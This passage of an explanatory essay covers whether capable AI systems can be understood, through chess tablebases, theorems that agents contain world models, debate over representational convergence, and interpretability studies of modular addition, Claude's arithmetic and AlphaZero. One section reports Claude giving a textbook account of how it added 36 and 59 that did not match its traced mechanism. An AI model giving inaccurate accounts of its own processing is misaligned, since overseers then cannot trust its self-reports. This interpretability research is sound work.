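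The program begins by marking the checkmates, such as the position with Black's king in the corner on a8, White's king on b6 and White's queen on h8. It then marks every position from which White can move straight into a checkmate, such as the same position with the queen on h7 and White to move. Next it marks the positions in which Black must move and every legal move leads to a marked win for White. One of these has Black's king on b8, White's king on b6 and the queen on h7. Black can move only to a8, where the queen mates from h8, or to c8, where it mates from c7. The program repeats the last two steps, going back a move each time, until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

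With more pieces, the program must also mark Black's wins. When a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a smaller table it has already built. To play perfectly, a computer looks up the position after each legal move and picks the fastest win, a draw if no move wins, or the slowest loss if every move loses.

A king and queen can always checkmate a lone king within ten moves, and any club player can explain the plan: push the enemy king to the edge and bring up your own. With a few more pieces on the board, players no longer have such a plan. In the 1990s Lewis Stiller computed a win for king, rook and knight against king and two knights that takes 243 moves to reach the decisive capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster would play such endings no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

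A team in Moscow completed the seven-piece chess endgame tables in 2012. They cover hundreds of trillions of positions, and the longest forced mates in them take just under 550 moves. In a tournament these games would end in draws, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Partial work on eight pieces has found even longer wins. For hundreds of moves the pieces seem to move aimlessly, and nobody can say what White has gained between move 100 and move 200, although the table shows that mate is exactly a hundred moves nearer.

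Yet few machines are easier to understand than a tablebase. It works by lookup, and the program that fills it is short. The table is also provably correct, because the checkmates follow from the rules and each later mark is correct if the earlier ones are. A student could follow that proof in ten minutes and be sure that the computer's 212th move is best. But the shortest explanation she could get of the move's purpose would be the enormous tree of replies and counter-replies that follows from it.

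### Why limit the search to what people can follow?

Evolution, the wheel chains and the tablebase program all produced solutions that work, and none of them was restricted to solutions a person could explain. The general argument is that such a restriction can lower performance but never raise it. The methods a person can hold in mind are a small part of all the methods that work, so the best method overall must be at least as good as the best one in that part. This does not tell us how much better the best unexplainable method is, or whether any search would find it.

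Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes the history of AI shows that the gain is large. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress stalls, and general methods that can exploit more computing power, namely search and learning, eventually overtake theirs.

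One of Sutton's examples is chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to program by hand, so researchers should build systems that can discover things for themselves.

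Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) compares programming a neural network to ordering a grilled cheese sandwich in a restaurant and leaving the method to the kitchen.

Sutton's history is slightly oversimplified. Deep Blue judged positions by thousands of features, which its engineers chose and tuned with help from grandmasters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that image-recognising networks owe much to a human-designed structure that helps them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Explainable methods are also sometimes as accurate as opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has shown that a list of three or four rules about age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest about as well as a secret commercial formula that American courts have used.

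A bigger gap in the argument is that Sutton's lesson concerns what engineers put into a system. The system may still learn something familiar. According to the same Nautilus article, Google researchers looked inside an image network and found that its lower layers had become sensitive to edges, one of the features that earlier programmers wrote in by hand.

Humphreys argues that computers extend people's reasoning just as telescopes extended their senses. Nobody thinks astronomers should restrict themselves to what the naked eye can see. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he writes that humans are no longer the best authorities in a growing number of sciences. This creates what he calls the "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. A fully automated science could ignore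 human limits, he says, but the present mixture of people and machines cannot. On this view, people need intelligibility to decide when to trust a machine, but the machine can get the right answer without it.

### Where blind methods struggle

Critics can reply that lookup and blind search work only in small worlds. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so no tablebase will reach back to the opening. Running a school, for example, has no list of possible positions and no agreed end state to work backwards from.

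This is a good objection to tables, but learning does not need a table. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, plays superbly from the first move, and language models handle a much wider range of tasks. Any system that handles too many cases to list must contain some procedure shorter than the list, but a language model's procedure is made of billions of numbers, which is still far too long for a person to read.

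Trial and error is also slow. Evolution took billions of years, and every failed manioc recipe damaged somebody's health. Computers have made trials fast and safe where a program can score them at once, as in chess. But they haven't where the result takes decades to appear, as it did for Henrich's mother, and a person who can reason about causes has an advantage in those cases.

Another reply is that people can often explain afterwards what they could not have planned. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson's computer used a tablebase to defend with a rook against grandmaster Walter Browne's queen. Chess books listed this ending as a win for the queen, but Browne could not win it within fifty moves. After studying the ending, he played a second game and won the rook on the fiftieth move. The grandmaster John Nunn later filled several books with patterns he had found in tablebases. These cases are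 evidence against the claim that people will never understand a machine's play. But the tablebase played perfectly before anyone had learned from it, and nobody has explained the 500-move wins as Nunn explained the shorter ones.

The most serious difficulty arises when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* grants that a copied technique may keep working while circumstances stay the same, but argues that when the old materials run out or the environment shifts, its users will often need to know why it worked in order to adapt it. A system that must get something right the first time is in the same position, since it has no earlier successes to copy. It needs some way to predict what an action would do before taking it. The system could store that information in numbers that no person can read, but it would still need to have it.

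## Does success force agents to share an inner picture of the world?

If agents need to predict what their actions will do, those that predict well may form similar pictures of the world, because they all face the same world. If every capable machine had to share the human picture, machines would be more familiar inside than their billions of weights suggest. If success doesn't require this, a machine could be just as capable while organising the world in a way nobody would recognise. Theorists have tried to prove that success requires a model of the world, and experimenters have measured how similar trained networks are internally.

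### The good regulator

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked on the theory of control systems, published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a title that became a slogan. A regulator responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold, mild or hot, and heater settings of 2, 1 and 0 respectively keep the inside at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby measured success by how low a regulator kept the outcome's entropy, which is higher when the outcome is less predictable. A heater that chose at random between 1 and 2 on cold days would let the temperature vary, so it would do worse than one that always chose 2. Strictly, they proved that at least one of the best regulators responds to the same state in the same way every time. They would call the greenhouse's mapping from weather to heater settings a model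 of the weather.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, remark that it takes some imagination to get from Conant and Ashby's theorem to the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem allows the regulator's response to be the same for every state, a weakness John Wentworth had discussed in 2021. If a greenhouse is so well insulated that heater setting 1 keeps it steady in any weather, a heater stuck at 1 is a perfect regulator. By Conant and Ashby's standard it is also a model of the weather, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The regulator in the theorem also responds to the state directly, so it never has to predict anything.

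So the theorem does not count against the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a robot can behave intelligently by looking and reacting, without storing any description of its surroundings. To refute him, one would have to show that some kind of success is impossible without knowledge of how the world works.

### The tampered barometer

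Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind looked for that kind of success in agents that still do well after conditions change. Imagine an agent that checks a barometer before deciding whether to take an umbrella. On an ordinary day it only needs to know that low readings go with rain. Then it learns that a child has pushed the needle to "low". An agent that knew only the correlation would take the umbrella. To choose well, an agent has to ignore the reading, which means treating the weather as the cause of the reading and not the reverse.

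In the formal version, the environment is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each variable's value given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, which does not affect those variables, and receives a payoff. Someone then intervenes on a variable by a rule that ignores the others, or picks at random among several such interventions, and tells the agent what has been done. The agent's regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best possible average. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every such intervention, then for almost all tasks its choices determine the full causal diagram, including the probabilities, of the variables that affect the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the diagram recovered from the agent's choices may miss weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow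 in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the agent has no barometer and gets 1 for the right decision about the umbrella and 0 for the wrong one. We tell it that somebody will make it rain with probability *p*, and that otherwise the weather will take its usual course, with a chance of rain *r* that is unknown to us. The total chance of rain is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and a good agent takes the umbrella once this passes one half. If it switches at *p* = 3/8, then *r* must be 0.2, because 3/8 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 1/2. Repeating this with interference on other variables reveals which of them cause which.

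The "almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a roughly correct causal model can find a policy with low regret. The theorem's weak point is that it assumes an agent can cope with every possible interference on every variable, whereas a doctor who moves to a new ward has to cope with only a few changes she has been told about. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though a less complete diagram.

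### Reading a probability off a choice

The umbrella has no effect on the weather, but most agents change the world they act in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about such agents. It assumes that an agent can handle many different goals, whereas the previous theorem assumed that it could handle changed conditions.

An agent faces a door that sticks. The door is either shut or open, and the agent can push or pull it. Pulling shuts an open door, and pushing a shut door opens it with probability 0.7. The experimenter does not know this probability. The agent's task is to push the shut door ten times, pulling it shut again whenever it opens. If the agent's first move is a push, it succeeds if the door then opens at most *k* times in the ten trials. If its first move is a pull, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

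The better choice depends on *k*. When *k* is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 0.65, so a good agent starts with a pull. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 0.62, so it starts with a push. The experimenter offers the agent the choice for each *k* from 0 to 10, sees its first move change from pull to push at 7, and estimates the probability as 7/10. If the agent is perfect, a switch at 7 means the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred trials and a switch at 70, the range narrows to 0.694–0.704.

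Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and colleagues require only that the agent succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. It must do so for every goal up to some depth *n*, the number of sub-goals it has to achieve in order. (The ten pushes make a goal of depth 21: the opening move, then ten returns to the shut door and ten outcomes.) At δ = 0.1 the agent still has to switch at exactly 7. At δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate gets correspondingly rougher. In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the estimate satisfies

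|estimate − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Greater depth can even make up for poor performance. If an agent succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 10,001, the probability can still be recovered from it to within 0.065.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state in full and does not choose at random. The agent must be good at reaching its goals, but it need not have consistent preferences or probabilities.

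Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violate the assumptions behind its error bound. They trained agents on records of random actions in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound did not guarantee accurate estimates. The estimates were still good, and as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error shrank roughly as 1/√*n*.

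### Why short-sighted agents escape

Suppose an agent cares only about the very next moment. If it wants a shut door open, it pushes, because pulling never opens a shut door. It would push whether pushing worked seven times in ten or two times in ten. To act perfectly, it needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a perfect agent of this kind puts no bounds on what any of the probabilities could be. But goals with many steps can depend on how often something happens, and an agent cannot choose well between "at most seven times" and "more than seven times" without some idea of the probability.

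The theorem doesn't apply to specialists either. A cuckoo chick pushes eggs out of the nest and a chess tablebase finds the fastest checkmate, but neither can take on other goals, so neither needs a general model of its surroundings. Brooks may be right about agents like these, but if the theorem is right, he is wrong about any agent that can pursue a wide range of distant goals.

### A table of answers would qualify

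The theorem applies to every competent agent, however it works inside, even a giant table listing the right move for every goal and situation. Such a table contains the door's 0.7 only in the sense that its entries change from pull to push at *k* = 7. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that one can regard any policy as containing one implicitly.

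Richens and Everitt are more hopeful about what people could get from it. They discuss the worry that opaque systems perform well without helping people understand, citing evidence that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is accurate but has not improved biologists' grasp of how proteins fold. They answer that we can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. But in both theorems the experimenter starts with a list of the variables or states, already labelled in terms like "shut" and "open". Nobody has such a list for a cell or an economy. Even with one, the model of a modest environment with a thousand states and ten actions would be a table of ten million probabilities, which people could look things up in but could not grasp as a whole.

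The theorems show that two agents that both succeed at deep goals in the same environment must carry roughly the same information about it, even if they encode it differently. They may still differ about rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001, the estimate of an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 could be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true figure. They may also differ about causes, since an agent can pursue many goals in an unchanging world without knowing whether the barometer moves the weather or the weather moves the barometer. It needs to know this only if it has to cope with tampering.

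Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts competently according to its own model, which may be wrong. They show that the same questions then recover the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. This bears on Davidson's problem of interpreting a stranger. An interpreter could work out what an unfamiliar agent believes about sticking doors without sharing a language with it, as long as she could set it goals and assume that it pursued them sensibly.

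Two papers from early 2026 continue this work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds when agents see only part of their environment, a case the 2025 proof left open. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) aims to prove similar theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

### Comparing two networks by their neighbours

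Networks can share information yet store it in completely different ways, so researchers have to measure whether they also store it in the same way. A network represents an input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Comparing two networks' lists number by number is useless because one may have 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and their positions don't correspond. Researchers instead compare the relations between points, such as which inputs each network places close together.

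In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues used this approach to argue for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network has learned from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are like shadows of a more basic reality. Their reasoning resembles Minsky's argument that minds searching among simple ideas find the same ones. They argued that training favours simple solutions, and that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

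Suppose network A sees photographs of five things, network B reads their captions, and each arranges them along a line. (Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.)

| | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog | 10 | dog |
| dog | 3 | wolf | 11 | cat |
| wolf | 5 | dog | 15 | dog |
| car | 20 | lorry | 100 | lorry |
| lorry | 24 | car | 130 | car |

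The two networks have the same nearest neighbour for every item except the dog, so their overlap is 4/5. Two unrelated networks would score 1/4 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. In practice, researchers compare the *k* nearest neighbours of each of *n* inputs and average the share that the two networks have in common. For unrelated networks, the expected share is *k*/(*n* − 1).

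The distances in A and B match much less closely. In A, the wolf is three times as far from the car as from the cat, and in B it is 17 times as far. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) accounts for such differences by comparing all the pairwise similarities at once, and gives a score from 0 to 1. Huh's team mostly used neighbour overlap. It reported only "a very weak trend" when it used CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

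### Plato or Aristotle?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suspected that some of the convergence came from how it was measured. They found that both width and depth can raise bigger networks' scores without making the networks more alike. Wider networks have representations with more dimensions, and when there are many dimensions but few test inputs, CKA gives even unrelated networks a score well above zero. Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers of two networks to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 80-layer networks have 6,400, and with more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance.

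To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that each photograph goes with the wrong caption, then repeat the procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to see how high a score chance alone can produce. They then set any original score below a threshold near the top of that range to zero and rescale the rest. For instance, with a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2.

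After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared in CKA and other global measures. Vision and language models still overlapped in which items they placed near each other, but the distances between those items did not agree. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's pupil, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

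*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the paper compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that joins all the points. In the example, both networks have the same tree (cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car, car–lorry) despite their different distances. In real vision and language models, agreement on the tree remained after the correction and generally rose with capability, but it weakened as the comparison required closer agreement on the lengths of the links.

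In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues questioned both revisions. The tree always includes the link between a point and its nearest neighbour, and they found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. So agreement on the tree is mostly neighbour overlap again.

Shi and colleagues argue, against Gröger and colleagues, that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The score that the best pair of layers reaches by chance depends on how many dimensions a network effectively uses. If larger networks use more dimensions, the correction takes more away from their scores. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of individual models, without comparing any two. When they instead fixed the layer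 in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the data as Huh's team had, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Another study that Shi and colleagues discuss found that neighbour overlap collapses when the test contains many more inputs. Shi and colleagues reply that the ten nearest of a million photographs are much closer together than the ten nearest of a thousand, so the larger test requires finer distinctions. When *k*, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed almost steady.

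All these groups accept that capable networks agree on neighbours more than chance would explain. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that this is because a network may represent a thing by adding up the codes for its attributes, so that "cat" and "dog" both include furry, four-legged and kept as a pet. Things that share many attributes will then be neighbours in any network that has learned those attributes, but the distances between them will differ if one network gives more weight to fur and another to being a pet. They also found that language models agree better about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if having few examples makes the codes noisy.

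That leaves open how much of the likeness comes from the world and how much from engineers building networks in the same way. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in simulated tasks such as steering through a maze and pushing a block. They varied only the pre-trained vision system that supplied the input. Networks whose vision systems used the transformer design, the usual one in language models, became more alike as training went on, but one with an older, convolutional design (ResNet) did not. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference in design, but the ResNet version was also the worst at four of the five tasks. It succeeded at pushing the block 26% of the time, against 90% for the network they used as the standard of comparison. A defender of Huh's hypothesis could say that the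 ResNet version was not yet capable enough to converge.

### Alike on the way in, different on the way out

Two networks that represent a question in the same way may still process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance, from the model's internal numbers, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

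The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If similarity came from getting reality right, we would expect the opposite, which is what happened in mathematics (0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, though they admit they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

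These figures need caution because Usama and Chang used CKA without the correction for chance. In one of their checks, networks with random weights scored 0.864 against each other and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score may be weak evidence of what the models have learned. Their claim that models share information about correctness but hardly use it rests on a classifier that was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The late divergence may simply reflect the models' different vocabularies, since a model's last layers prepare its next piece of text. The sharp drop is still evidence against assuming that models with similar representations must reason alike.

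### Models and brains

If all good representations converge, those in neural networks should come to resemble those in the human brain. To test this, researchers usually have people read or listen to a story in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and give a language model the same story. They then find the weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that best predicts activity at each place in the brain. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's "brain score".

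*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that they support Huh's hypothesis. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, and in one the score rose with the logarithm of model size. In another, part of the match between models and brains remained after the researchers controlled for how well the models predicted the next word, so skill at that task did not fully explain the match.

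Width is a problem here too, because a larger model supplies more numbers to fit to the brain data. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions. After they accounted for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. But López-Cardona and colleagues also cite work in which particular linguistic properties contributed to the match, so having more numbers to fit cannot explain all of it.

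Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. With more text, models kept improving at predicting the next word but hardly came any closer to matching the brain.

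## Can people understand how capable systems work inside?

Two networks, or a network and a brain, may represent the same things and still do different calculations with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what calculations a network does with its representations. They look for patterns in its internal numbers, guess what calculation these patterns carry out, and change some of the numbers to see if the output changes as they predicted. When they fail to explain a mechanism, it may be beyond human understanding, or it may only be unlike human methods and nobody has yet found the right way to describe it.

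### Adding by turning a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network did this with the numbers 0 to 112, starting again at 0 after 112. The network had learned from examples, without being given a method, to treat each number as a rotation.

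On this 113-hour clock, 50 + 80 is 17, because the ordinary sum is 130, which is 17 more than 113. Each hour is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.186, so 50 becomes a turn of 159.29 degrees and 80 a turn of 254.87 degrees. Together they make 414.16 degrees, which is a full circle plus 54.16 degrees. Dividing 54.16 by 3.186 gives 17.

The network stores each turn as a cosine and a sine, which give the position of a point on the circle. For 50 these are −0.935 and 0.354, and for 80 they are −0.261 and −0.965. It then combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

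cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965) = 0.586

This is the cosine of 54.16 degrees, and a similar identity gives the sine.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains how the network chooses an answer. In effect, it turns the circle back by each possible answer and scores how close this comes to the starting point, using the cosine of the remaining angle. Turning back by 17 leaves no angle, so 17 scores 1, but 18 scores 0.998, which is almost as high. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from several rotations at different speeds. On a rotation 40 times as fast, each hour is a turn of about 127 degrees, so 18 scores −0.61 while 17 still scores 1.

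No school teaches addition this way, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by examining the weights and removing parts of the calculation to see the effect. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which built on their work, calls the algorithm "completely understandable".

They also found out how the network learned it. The network first memorised the sums it had seen, much like the lookup table in Yudkowsky's parable. Long afterwards it quite suddenly began to get new sums right, which researchers call grokking. But the rotations had been gradually growing stronger while the memorised answers were still there, and accuracy on new sums jumped as training removed those answers. Millière and Rathkopf use this as an example of poor performance hiding competence, since for a while the network contained a general method of adding but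 the memorised answers interfered with it.

Multiplication on the same kind of clock seemed much harder to explain. When researchers looked for rotations in networks that had learned it, they found every possible speed at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had been using the wrong mathematical description. On a clock with seven hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 3⁰ is 1, 3¹ is 3, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6, 3⁴ is 4 and 3⁵ is 5. This turns multiplication into addition. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which is 5 more than 7.) Analysing the network in terms of these exponents revealed a few clear rotations instead of every possible speed.

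So a mechanism can seem impossible to understand until someone finds the right notation, as with the quantum-optics experiments that Krenn's group redrew as graphs. But clock arithmetic is an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians had worked out the relevant theory long ago. Even here, an explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Nanda and colleagues had found between three and eight rotation speeds, whereas a simpler type of network used about half as many speeds as the clock has hours, or about 56 for a 113-hour clock. Changing the training settings also produced different circuits. The paper argues that all these circuits implement one abstract algorithm.

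### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. A single unit in a language model is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers trained a stand-in for parts of the model, made of 30 million features that each respond to something narrower, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how these features influenced one another, then tested their findings by changing features in the original model.

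For 36 + 59, researchers found two pathways working at the same time in a language model. One estimated the sum at roughly 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither pathway carries a one. Many people also know the one-digit sums by heart, but they don't usually combine them with an estimate like this.

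The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the feature helped the model predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is part of a general procedure rather than one memorised sum.

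Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the calculation in that conversation, they found the same two pathways as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to add by a separate process.

The model's explanation correctly justifies 95 but misdescribes how the model got there. So correct arithmetic, and even a good argument for the result, is little evidence that a model has described its own mechanism correctly. One example cannot show how often such descriptions are wrong. The model also gave this explanation after answering, whereas steps that a model writes before answering may help produce the answer.

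### Parts that can be swapped

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that one group of features represented the operation of finding an opposite, another represented smallness, and a third represented the language. These features resemble the recombinable symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds must have.

The researchers could separately change the model's features for the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". When they replaced the language features, it gave the same answer in another language. A lookup table with a separate entry for each question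 would have no part that represented "opposite" in all of them.

The symbols are not very tidy, though. To change the operation, the researchers had to make the synonym features about six times as active as normal. An important step also happened in the model's attention layers, which move information from one word to another and which the method does not explain. And the model doesn't always rely only on a chain of separate steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

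### What a model can put into words

Claude's wrong account of its own addition raises the question of which parts of its processing a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in newer versions of Claude. For each word or piece of a word that a model can produce, they measured how small changes to the model's internal numbers affect its tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these measurements over a thousand texts to get a pattern of numbers for each word. They then check which patterns are present as the model works, which gives them a list of words it is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them.

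In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" showed up in its middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

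A single swap could also affect many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent to match. But the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may calculate with small numbers somewhere else, or may represent them in a way the method does not detect. The first possibility might help explain why Claude could not describe how it added 36 and 59. But in a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the words for 21, 42 and 49 did appear in the right order.

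Gurnee and colleagues compare this reportable part of the model to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside our awareness, and we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. The reportable part of Claude holds about 25 words at a time and accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers.

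Much of what the model does seems to bypass the reportable part. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, it continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and broke its own lines at about the right place. No character count appeared in the reportable part while it did this, and altering any count there made no difference. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, the count appeared, and altering the count changed the answer. So a model can use information for one task without having it in reportable form, and can make it reportable when another task requires it.

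The researchers also suppressed the ten most active words at each point, except those the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, the model answered almost none of the two-step questions correctly, but it could still identify grammatical sentences and positive reviews.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss what this means for consciousness. Both helped develop the theory as it applies to the brain, and they discussed the study several times with one of the researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Gurnee and colleagues claim that people can read some of the model's unspoken reasoning as English words, and they take no position on whether it experiences anything.

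Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model has combined these ideas. For "John loves Mary", the method might list "John", "loves" and "Mary", the same words it would list for "Mary loves John". It therefore cannot show the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about, although the model may well have that structure.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

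People can already add, find opposites and count a spider's legs, but AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of those ideas and teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by looking ahead, and its network turns each position it considers into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared positions from lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions from lines it rejected, and looked for a weighted sum of the numbers that was higher for the preferred positions. For example, if each list had only two numbers, the preferred positions might be (3, 1) and (4, 2) and the rejected ones (1, 2) and (2, 1). Only the first number separates the two groups, so the sum would use it alone. The researchers treated a sum like this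 as a candidate concept.

They kept only candidate concepts that were new and teachable. To count as new, a concept had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether the weaker version chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions.

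The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally attempted a new set. All four did better on the last set than on the first, though some improved much more than others.

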